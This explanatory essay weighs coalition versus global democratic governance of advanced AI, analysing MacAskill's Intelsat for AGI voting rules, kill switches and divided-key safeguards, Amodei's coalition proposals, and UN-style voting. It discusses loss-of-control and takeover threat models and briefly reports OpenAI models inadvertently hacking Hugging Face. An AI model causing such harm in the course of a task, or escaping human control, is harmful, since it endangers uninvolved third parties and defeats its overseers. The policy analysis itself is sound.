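# Should a global democratic body or a coalition of democracies govern the development of advanced AI?

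## What is being decided, and why does it matter who governs AI development?

A few private companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and the leading ones are American. Some researchers and governments think this work will soon be too important for one company or one country to control. They want several countries to oversee it together, but they disagree about which ones. Some propose a coalition of democracies, governed by a limited set of democratic states that would normally include the United States. Others propose a global democratic body, in which all states or all people have a say under a democratic voting or selection rule.

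Much of the disagreement depends on what people expect AI to become. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training such a model produces its *weights*, the numbers that make it up, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. *Compute* is the computing power that AI needs, supplied by specialised chips. Developers use it to train a model and then to run copies of it, so a project with more chips can run more copies at once.

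*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, and more cheaply, as defined in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it less strictly, as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans, and they note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might follow AGI quickly through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI does AI research and so sharply speeds up its own progress. I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, arguing that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could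 design even better machines (quoted in Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

### What "governing" can mean

People use "governing AI development" to mean at least three things. A *joint project* is an organisation, owned and overseen by several governments, that develops AI or contracts others to develop it. A *licensing authority* lets others develop AI, but inspects them and can refuse permission. A *standards body* writes tests and rules, and relies on others to enforce them.

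Proposals often mix these. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested both that major governments might set up a project for existing efforts to join, and that the world would probably need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. By July 2026 the heads of three leading companies had each published a plan, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a US federal agency that can block a model's release, modeled on the aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, whose reviews would start as voluntary and could become mandatory. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets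 as leverage. Under all three plans, the United States would set the terms and companies would continue to build the AI.

The difference affects what countries gain by joining and how much it matters who is left out. Members of a joint project would decide what the AI is for and who may use it. Members of an inspectorate could stop a dangerous system, but membership would not give them a safe system of their own. A joint project could work with a handful of countries, whereas an inspectorate could not inspect frontier developers in countries that were not members.

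### Which countries, and how they decide

Debates about whether a coalition or a global body should govern AI tend to merge two questions: which countries take part, and whether control is democratic. Brookings (2026) describes two meetings with very different participants, held within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. The G7 included frontier AI executives in its leaders' talks at Évian, and the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Who attended these meetings does not determine how much weight each participant has when they disagree.

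The International Monetary Fund is global but not democratic. Nearly every state belongs to it, but votes depend mostly on a formula that measures the size of each member's economy. Amending the fund's rules takes 85% of the votes, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block an amendment alone, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Power can also be unequal in a body of democracies. In the "Intelsat for AGI" plan that Forethought favours, nine democracies would found the project, and the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide most matters over the objections of the other eight. Those eight governments would still answer to their own voters, but could do little if those voters disliked what the project did.

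### The alternatives on the table

An international arrangement can only be better or worse than something else, and writers usually compare four options:

- Private companies develop AGI under regulation. This is roughly the American position now. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among recent and pending state laws, while federal proposals compete to replace them.
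- The US government runs a project alone. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.
- A coalition of democracies runs a joint project.
- A global body runs one, in most versions under the UN.

Forethought tentatively ranks the coalition first among the options it considers feasible, but concedes that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. Its main hesitation is that well-regulated private development might concentrate power less than any government project would, and might be less bureaucratic.

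### How an AGI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar present as work in progress, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. That possibility is a reason to treat the choice among these four as much more than another argument about industrial regulation and trade.

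Their argument starts with who controls the AI within the project. Suppose developers can align an AI, meaning they can make it act as they intend. Someone must then write down those intentions in what companies call a constitution or model specification. No such document covers every case, and someone must also have the power to amend it. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say. The board then controls how the AGI behaves and, by default, the more capable systems the AGI builds.

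This is more than a matter of company procedure because very few AIs could end up making most decisions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its few smartest AIs. About ten "minds" would then decide almost everything. Kokotajlo says that nobody currently chooses the values of those minds, because nobody knows how to specify them reliably. MacAskill and Hadshar explicitly assume that this problem is solved.

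If an intelligence explosion takes the project from AGI to superintelligence before anyone else gets there, the project may gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. MacAskill and Hadshar speculate that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, or disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It might also prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. This last possibility matters most, because a project that can shut down every other programme can make its lead permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise treats forcibly stopping all other AI programmes as a central use of such an advantage. The project could still hand power back at that point, for instance by publishing the weights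 or giving them to elected leaders, but whether to do so would be its own choice.

How likely this is depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the explosion. Speed determines how much a head start matters. If capability, on some measure, doubles every six months, a project three months ahead of its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes it about ninety times as capable. Scale is how far capability rises in total, which depends on how long the rapid progress lasts. Concentration is how much of this progress the project can make without outsiders, such as chipmakers, who could otherwise slow it down or bargain with it.

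Recent modelling bears on whether these conditions will hold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. This is the concentrated case, because a project that needs no new chips does not depend on chipmakers. Research effort must yield returns above one in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it gets out of each unit of compute. Otherwise, progress slows down. The central estimates are 3.45 and 1.07 respectively, with wide margins that extend below one in both cases. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulation runs. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and for experiments, either of which could prevent an explosion in cases where the model produces one.

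In some models, AI capability goes to infinity at a fixed date. Ord shows that this requires the time it takes to build each new AI, with help from the previous one, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord expects the fastest phase of growth to end once that time can shrink no further, which makes the most extreme growth less likely. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and Ord thinks AI-driven research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

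The kind of organisation developing AI also matters. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to end up as a world government, because its own government has far more hard power and can monitor it or take it over. Events in 2026 support this view, as US export controls put two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the directive behind this as a direct expression of the control the United States can exert over any AI lab. A government project faces no such control at home. Foreign states could still threaten it with war or cut off parts of its chip supply, but those threats are less effective against a coalition that includes the chip-supplying countries and leaves fewer potential enemies outside.

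By MacAskill and Hadshar's own reasoning, a coalition is more likely than a single country to become a world government, because it is harder for outsiders to check. They conclude that the coalition's internal checks matter a great deal, and they prefer having several democratic governments in charge rather than one. Someone who wanted above all to avoid a world government could accept the same premises and prefer regulated companies. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim to have ruled that out. They argue only that their scenario makes a democratic coalition more desirable than it would otherwise be.

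### Where the argument can break

The most direct reply is that competitors may stay close. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. Proponents of racing seem to assume that some level lets its owner dominate everyone below, including a rival one level down. Dominance may instead require level 30 against level 15, and a lead that large is hard to build because followers can train on the leader's outputs or steal its weights. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-step scale, where the top step withstands a determined effort by a well-resourced state. They also cite research suggesting that military strength will still depend on large numbers of weapons, such as drones, that factories have to produce.

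Other states may also try to stop a rival before it builds superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. A government that believes this has a motive for sabotage or even war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would go to war, because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons and a rival's research looks harmless from outside. They think the risk would rise if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

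Both replies weaken as the intelligence explosion gets faster. If capability doubles every two weeks, weights stolen in March are of little use by June, and making a threat and having it believed takes time. So the observation that rivals are only months behind counts heavily against MacAskill and Hadshar if progress stays near its present pace, but it does not refute them by itself.

Nuclear deterrence is a different kind of obstacle because it can work even if the follower falls behind. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that if nuclear arsenals survive AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world. They think the arsenals may well survive because the weapons use old technology, no network connects them, and seawater limits how well any sensor can find a submarine. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead models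 a race in which the follower has no credible second strike, because an aligned AGI lets the leader dominate in every domain. In that model, a country that waits does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe. This result depends on the leader's total dominance, which Goldstein and Salib question, and nobody has evidence that settles the matter.

The scenario also assumes alignment, because a world government needs a governing board that the AI obeys. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rapid explosion makes loss of control more likely, and if humans lose control, no project holds the advantage. The scenario therefore needs an explosion fast enough to outrun every rival but orderly enough for the board to stay in command. If a software-driven explosion is roughly an even bet, as Tadepalli's simulations suggest, the full scenario must be less likely than that, because the project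 must also keep its lead, keep control and withstand other countries' threats. Given the consequences, it is still far too likely to ignore.

### What remains if no project can dominate

Even if rivals were evenly matched, countries without frontier developers would have reason to want a say, because AI can harm people who had no part in building it and no vote on the precautions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts the incident among several breaches behind renewed calls for curbs. A loss of control over more capable AI could harm such people on a far larger scale.

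AGI would also shift military power. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI could win proxy wars even while its rivals' nuclear arsenals deterred an attack on their own territory. Most states outside any likely coalition have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, so they would be much more exposed. A government that can suspend a model, or reserve early access to it, also affects which foreign hospitals and firms can use it.

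The case for a joint project rests heavily on the fear that whoever builds AGI first will decide everything afterwards. The kind of governance that seems worth fighting over depends on whether that fear is justified. If it isn't, licensing and inspection could deal with much of the danger to outsiders, and countries could correct a badly designed institution later. If it is, nobody might get the chance to negotiate another voting rule after the first project's.

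## What would a coalition of democracies look like in practice?

Under a plan by William MacAskill that Forethought published in January 2026, each government in the coalition would own part of an AI developer. The plan includes a voting rule for the project and ends with a draft treaty in plain English, though MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong. In June 2026, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a much looser coalition, in which democracies would coordinate their AI rules and share chips. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and joining would not give it a stake in an AI developer.

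### Who would found Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill named his project after Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents as proof that such a multilateral project can work. Five of the project's nine founders already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes": the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. MacAskill picks the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the chip industry cannot do without them, which gives them hard power over AI. He would like a small group of democracies to form a bloc before negotiating with the United States, since a bloc would bargain better and could restrain the United States more effectively afterwards.

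MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, although its chipmaker TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips and he wants TSMC to expand its output for the project. He does this to make it more likely that China, which claims the island, will one day join. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he suggests that Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", as it does in the World Trade Organization, and perhaps get equity at a reduced price in exchange for providing chip factories. It would still lack the founders' vote and physical safeguards, so a democracy that the project badly needs would have less protection than New Zealand, for the sake of Chinese participation that may never come. MacAskill does not offer China a founder's seat either, because he presumes the United States would refuse.

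Other governments, economic areas such as the EU, and companies could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules. The draft treaty limits companies to those worth more than $1 trillion. The terms don't require later members to be democracies. If China bought all the equity on offer to later members, 23% of the total, it would own more of the project than America's eight partners put together. But it could not become a founder, and founder status matters more than the size of a member's holding.

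### What members would give up

Members would stop competing with the project. In his summary, MacAskill would have them ban all frontier training runs outside it, but his draft treaty is milder. It limits the training of a model to 10^27 operations, or a thousand trillion trillion calculations. A member could exceed the limit if the project approved and the member accepted oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". A member could therefore train a very large model for drug design, for example, but not one that could do the work of AI researchers and so help set off an intelligence explosion. The project could change the limit over time, and would probably have to, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations.

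The project would contract one or more companies to build the AI (MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and would own the models they produced. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down at crucial points. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly accept that if it gave developers more control over the process, including the ability to stop and start. He also thinks the opportunity is temporary. On current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments may find it politically hard to spend that much on a single project, let alone ten times as much.

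A large lead makes the world safer only if whoever holds it actually slows down. The project's members would have to make that decision, so it would depend a good deal on who wins their votes.

### Counting the votes

Votes are proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, countries "in good standing" 10%, and later buyers the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, so it would need support from other shareholders to pass them, but it could block them alone.

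Whether it could also pass one alone depends on which shares count as votes, and MacAskill's plan does not settle this. Companies that buy equity get no vote, and nobody can cast the votes of unsold shares. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The plan ties voting share to equity, which would give those countries votes. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries can be in good standing without being members, so perhaps their equity only earns them a share of the profits. The figures below are calculated from the published equity shares, and only the first percentage appears in the plan.

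| Shares that count as votes | Total | US share of the vote | Points the US needs from others to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity, with governments owning the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All equity except half of the 23%, which companies own | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | none |

When the project opened, before anyone had bought later shares, one of the bottom two rows would apply, and the United States would pass the two-thirds test without an ally. In the 77-share case it would pass narrowly, with 52 shares against a threshold of 51.3. It would need an ally if other governments bought more than one point of the 23. In the founders-only case, it would need one only if they bought more than 11 points. Any points that companies bought instead would not dilute the American vote.

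The United States would not start with complete control if major decisions needed two thirds of all equity, including shares that nobody could vote. The nine founders together hold 67%, just over two thirds, so if countries in good standing had no votes, almost any one of America's partners could block a major decision on opening day. A negotiator could easily miss this difference in how shares are counted.

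In MacAskill's summary, two thirds of the founding members must also agree to any major decision, regardless of their equity. With nine founders, that means six votes, so the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four partners could block a decision. Without this rule, the partners would be only foreign investors in an American programme when it came to major decisions.

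The draft treaty leaves out the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the vote share for a decision. On either of the two narrow counts, the treaty as written would let the United States alone choose which company develops AGI, declare a country out of good standing and amend the treaty. It could also refuse new members, which would keep other governments from buying shares that would dilute its vote. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill includes the test in both his summary and his detailed table.

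The boundary between major and ordinary decisions matters about as much. The treaty's list of major decisions includes deploying a model, releasing its weights, and setting constraints on the AI's constitution. MacAskill's example of such a constraint is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person, which addresses the fear that whoever controls the project's AI will control everything else. The list doesn't include changing the 10^27 limit or deciding when to start the next training run. The United States has a simple majority, which by default would be enough to decide both.

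MacAskill requires a supermajority to agree on a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that tie further development to safeguards. Those rules could govern training runs if members wrote them strictly enough. Members would also have to specify whether using a new model for AI research inside the project counts as deploying it. If it does not, the project could go through much of an intelligence explosion without making any decision that its members had classed as major.

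### Kill switches and a divided key

A voting rule restrains the United States only if it accepts the result when it loses a vote. Half of the project's compute would be on American territory, and MacAskill worries that the US government might take over the data centres once they contained AGI. He proposes two physical safeguards against this.

The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If one could, a founder with one or two per cent of the equity could shut down the whole project, a much stronger power than its vote. That would deter an American takeover, but it would also let one government threaten a shutdown over an unrelated dispute. MacAskill thinks the United States might not accept this. His notes include a milder version from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder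 owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. A founder could then punish a breach without being able to stop the project, and the United States would presumably keep whatever chips it owned.

The other safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide them so that at least six of the nine founders must agree before anyone can decrypt them. MacAskill proposes this only if it is technically feasible, and Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In outline, the project would treat the decryption key as a number, choose a random curve (a polynomial of degree five) whose height at zero is that number, and give each founder the curve's height at a different nonzero point. Any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the key. Five founders would learn nothing about the key, because their points would be equally consistent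 with every possible key.

If each founding member held one share of the key, any six allies with a copy of the encrypted weights could unlock them without American consent, even though the voting rule gives the United States a veto over releasing them. Engineers could prevent this by making the American share required to unlock the weights, and Washington would probably ask for that.

A bigger limitation is that chips normally need decrypted weights to run a model. The divided key protects a model in storage, but once the founders have unlocked it and it is running in an American data centre, its protection depends on the hardware and on whoever guards the building. The kill switch could then stop the data centre, but it could not recall a copy someone had already made. Each safeguard partly makes up for the other's weaknesses, but neither would do much against a host government that prepared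 its seizure carefully and acted before the others noticed.

Neither one appears in the draft treaty, which guarantees only that half the compute will be outside the United States. The founders' test is also missing, so the treaty contains none of the main protections MacAskill relies on to keep the United States from acting alone. He drafted it as a temporary arrangement, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the project achieved the kind of dominance he and Hadshar describe, the United States would negotiate the permanent arrangement from a far stronger position than it has today.

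### What countries outside would get

Countries that never join could still benefit if they are in good standing, which means they have verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission and have not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. They could then buy restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of "newly-valuable resources". They could not buy frontier chips, which the treaty reserves for members. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

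The 10% of equity set aside for these countries would give each of them a small share. Half is divided equally among them and half by population. If all 184 UN members outside the founding nine qualified, each would get about 0.03% of the project from the equal half. India, with nearly a fifth of their combined population, would get roughly another 1% from the other half. America's eight founding partners would average nearly 2% each, but they have to pay for it. If AGI came to produce most of the world's output, though, even 1% of the profits would be an enormous sum, so a poor country might reasonably care more about whether the payments would arrive than about the percentage.

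Countries outside the project would have little means of making its members keep their promises. Under the draft, the members decide which countries are in good standing, and a country that lost its standing would have no court to appeal to. The promise not to violate sovereignty depends on the members' willingness to keep it once they have AI that nobody else can match. MacAskill includes these benefits partly out of fairness and partly to give other countries a reason not to steal model weights or race. That incentive would work well while other countries could still race, but less well once the project was far ahead.

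MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get some meaningful international control over AGI. He has become less confident in the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for setting up something this unusual.

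### Amodei's looser coalition

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI partly because of its military value. He imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, of whom a government could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture and so on. He thinks a country three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published by his company, Anthropic, likewise argues that democracies must lead in developing AI, and that they already have a substantial lead in compute, partly because of American export controls.

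Chips are therefore central to the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to keep them from adversaries. They would use AI to defend one another, pooling intelligence and making sure they had enough cyberdefences and drones between them. They would also cooperate on more ordinary business, such as approving new medicines faster and supporting workers who lose their jobs.

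On safety, each country would regulate its own companies under compatible standards. Each national regulator would resemble the federal one that Amodei wants for the United States. An independent tester would check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The regulator would then decide whether to block the model's release. Companies would face similar tests in different countries, and regulators could learn from one another's methods.

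Amodei's coalition would start with like-minded democracies, then admit other countries willing to meet its standards, and ideally end up including the whole world. His proposal includes no common institution to run it, and no joint project, board or vote. He does not specify who would decide whether an applicant had met the standards, or what would happen if a member stopped meeting them. In practice, each government that supplies chips or chipmaking equipment would decide for itself whom to supply, and the United States would have the most to offer.

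The United States could have trouble meeting the coalition's standards. Amodei would require members to have safeguards against AI-powered repression like those he recommends for the United States. One would stop government agencies from buying Americans' data from private firms for mass analysis, which he acknowledges is legal now. Another would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. So the coalition's most important member would have to change its own laws before it could insist that others comply. Without a common decision procedure, the other members could not make it change them, and they would probably not exclude it.

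This gap bears on the worry that one government might use AGI to dominate everyone else. Amodei partly shares this worry. He thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. But the checks he describes are nearly all domestic: courts that could switch off autonomous weapons, regulators with power over companies, and company bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Although these might well protect Americans, a Dutch or Japanese government that objected to what the US government was doing with AI would have no formal role in any of them.

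### What the September essay changed

Three months later, Amodei proposed negotiating with authoritarian governments as they are, whereas the June proposal had offered them benefits only if they met the coalition's standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies must slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. He set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

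*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the deals with Beijing that Amodei considered, from most to least likely. A ban on using AI for biological weapons looked feasible. The two countries could also have models tested before release through a global standards body, although Amodei thought it would be hard to give such a body any power to enforce its rules. A limit on how fast AI could improve itself was only just possible. It would be modelled on the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear arsenals. He thought a full pause unlikely any time soon.

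The standards body is the closest Amodei comes to proposing a global institution, and it would test models but not govern anyone's project. The rest of his international position stayed the same or hardened. He still wants to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He also wants a crackdown on smuggling, remote use of chips abroad, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

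These controls now have an extra purpose, which is to preserve the lead that would let democracies slow AI development. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slowed by more, he says, Chinese projects would overtake them, neglect safety, and perhaps gain the means to dominate them militarily. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes this argument and attacks it, objecting that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China care less about losing control of AI.

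Taken literally, Amodei's rule leaves very little time. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. But his company, Anthropic, describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" on model intelligence. If the lead is only months, democracies acting alone cannot get that year or two under his rule. They would need either an agreement with China, which he considers difficult, or chip controls that make the lead much longer. The coalition's policy of denying chips is therefore also part of its safety policy.

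Someone would also have to measure the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but points out that a country can be ahead on benchmarks and behind in robotics or in using AI in factories. For him, a gap matters if it lets one side do something to the other that it could not do before. This is a problem for the rule because companies that wanted to keep going could always cite the measure on which China was closest, and Amodei's essays do not propose that a common body of democracies decide which measure counts.

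By November the emphasis had moved further towards the two largest powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the final step as the United States pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". This is one sentence in an essay mostly about American legislation, so it should not be given too much weight. Still, the allies who were supposed to form the coalition in June have less to do in the later essays. The second step concerns frontier companies in democratic countries, and nearly all the leading ones are American. Amodei has not withdrawn the proposal for a coalition, but he has not given it a joint project or a vote.

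### How the two designs differ

| | Intelsat for AGI | Amodei's coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Companies under contract to the project, which owns the models | Companies, which keep their models and answer to national regulators |
| Who decides | Members, by equity; major decisions also need six of nine founders | Each government for itself |
| Who may join | Buyers of equity who accept the rules, though never as founders | Democracies first, then any country that meets the standards |
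| What outsiders get | Restricted access, trade and some profit if they stay under the training limit | No guaranteed benefits; adversaries lose access to chips |

The two proposals differ in who would settle a dispute. Suppose the United States wanted to deploy a model that Britain, Canada, Japan and Germany all considered unsafe. In Intelsat for AGI, those four could block it if the final treaty kept the founders' test. If the project had divided the key as MacAskill suggests, they could also stop anyone from decrypting the stored weights. In Amodei's coalition, each of the four could refuse to let the model operate on its own territory, but the American government would still decide for the United States. The four could threaten to withhold chipmaking supplies, as they already can without a coalition.

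Neither plan has as clear an advantage for countries that want to build AI. A member of Amodei's coalition could develop its own frontier models with chips that its partners had agreed to share. Under MacAskill's plan, it would need the project's permission and could not automate AI research. France or India might therefore prefer the looser coalition, particularly if they doubted that a small equity stake in MacAskill's project would give them real influence. But several members might then race one another, and Amodei's common standards would have to be strict enough to restrain them, even though no central authority would enforce them.

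MacAskill and Amodei also set different conditions for countries that stay outside. MacAskill asks them to refrain from training large models and from attacking members, whatever their political system. Amodei wants to make staying outside steadily less attractive, and he expects members to reject AI-powered repression. An authoritarian country with no AI ambitions could be in good standing with MacAskill's project and collect its share of the profits, but it would have to change how it governs to join Amodei's coalition. Amodei hopes that coordination among members will help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, but he does not make this an entitlement.

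Amodei's plan would be far easier to start. Two governments could align their export controls next month, and others could follow at their own pace. MacAskill's plan would require a treaty, a great deal of public money, and American consent to at least some limits on American control. A looser coalition might be a reasonable first step if there is time to strengthen it later. If there isn't, its members will have helped American companies stay ahead without gaining any say over how those companies or their government use the resulting AI.

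### Anthropic's stake

Amodei runs a company that would benefit from his proposal. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the AI race, is preparing to go public, and has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. Denying chips to China would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Shultz similarly regards the complaint about distillation as a commercial concern presented as a matter of national security.

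Under MacAskill's plan, Intelsat for AGI, Anthropic might win a contract, but the project would own the models, and the company would need permission to train anything comparable for itself. Under Amodei's coalition, Anthropic would keep its models and could sell them in every member country. Amodei therefore has an interest in the looser design, though this does not show that he chose it for that reason. Most executives, and the present American government, would probably find it more natural too.

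Some of Amodei's proposals would also cost Anthropic money. A regulator could block its releases, and it has already committed to admitting outside evaluators before any law requires its rivals to do the same. Parekh notes that Amodei asked the government in June to block dangerous models, only days before it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But rules that bind every company equally can still benefit the leading one, so these costs are only weak evidence that commercial interest played no part.

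His argument about China has to be judged on its merits, but his conflict of interest is a good reason to look closely at what the proposal leaves out. The largest omission is any way for allied governments to overrule an American company or the American government. That omission happens to suit Anthropic, but it would also make the coalition much easier for Washington to accept.

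## What would a global democratic body look like in practice?

Both coalition designs leave most of the world's governments without a vote on how others develop AI. A global democratic body would give everyone a say, but its supporters disagree about how. Some would give every state an equal vote, some would give larger populations more votes, and some would let people chosen by lottery decide.

Suppose an American company is training a model that may be able to automate AI research, and a global body has to decide whether to pause the training.

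### One vote for each state

The United Nations General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so 97 states can carry a motion if everyone votes. On the UN's population projections for 2026, the 97 smallest members have about 285 million people in total, which is 3.4% of humanity and fewer than live in the United States. Their governments could therefore win a vote for the pause.

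The UN Charter requires two thirds of the votes on important questions, including peace and security, and a body that governed AI might copy this rule. A pause would then need 129 states, and the 129 smallest have about 9% of the world's people. But the higher threshold also makes a pause easier to block. Any 65 states could do so, and the 65 smallest have less than 1% of the world's people. These are extreme cases, because small states have little in common besides their size and would rarely all vote together.

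Forethought objects that, with one vote per country, about a hundred smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. UN population figures suggest the number is nearer sixty, since only countries with fewer than about 3.5 million people would have that much, but the objection still holds. A government could also gain votes by having parts of its country admitted as separate members, as the Soviet Union did when it secured UN seats for Ukraine and Belarus.

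Winning the vote would not stop the run, however, because the General Assembly can only recommend a pause. The Security Council can issue binding orders if nine of its fifteen members agree, but any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them. The United States and China could each protect their own training runs, so the Council could restrain only countries that no permanent member wanted to protect, and hardly any of those are likely to be training frontier models. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, would have removed the veto over punishing violators for much the same reason.

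A veto has the opposite effect if companies need permission before they start. China and the United States could then block every training run in each other's country, and France, with 0.8% of humanity, could stop frontier development everywhere. The treaty's drafters therefore have to decide what happens when members cannot agree, and with a veto, that decision may matter more than how many votes each country has.

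### Votes by population

If countries voted in proportion to population, India would have 17.8% of the votes, China 17.0%, and the United States 4.2%. The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI would own 67% of that project, but they would have only about 9% of the votes between them under this system.

India and China would together have just over a third of the votes, so they would need about 15 percentage points more to order a pause. They could get these from Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Russia. Those eight governments could then pause the American run even if every other country voted against the pause. If a pause required two thirds of the votes, India and China could block it together.

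| Rule | Smallest share of humanity whose governments could order a pause | Smallest share whose governments could block one |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, simple majority | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| One vote per state, two thirds | about 9% | 0.9% |
| Security Council | about 25%, if all five permanent members vote in favour | about 0.6% (the seven smallest elected members in 2026, voting together), or 0.8% (France alone, by veto) |
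| Votes by population, simple majority | just over 50% | 50% |
| Votes by population, two thirds | about 67% | just over 33% |

In these figures, a government's vote counts as the vote of everyone it governs. The Chinese government would cast 1.4 billion votes for people who never elected it, and an Indian government that most voters had opposed would still cast all of India's votes. A directly elected world parliament would avoid this problem, but China would have to hold free elections for its seats. A worldwide referendum would be too slow to decide on a training run that lasts a few months. So voting by population probably means that governments cast very large blocks of votes.

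### When voters can be copied

Population voting has another weakness that would appear only after AGI. Forethought points out that a country could then grow its population very fast by counting digital minds as citizens or by raising children with artificial wombs and robot carers. If each person had one vote, the fastest-growing country could seize control of the project.

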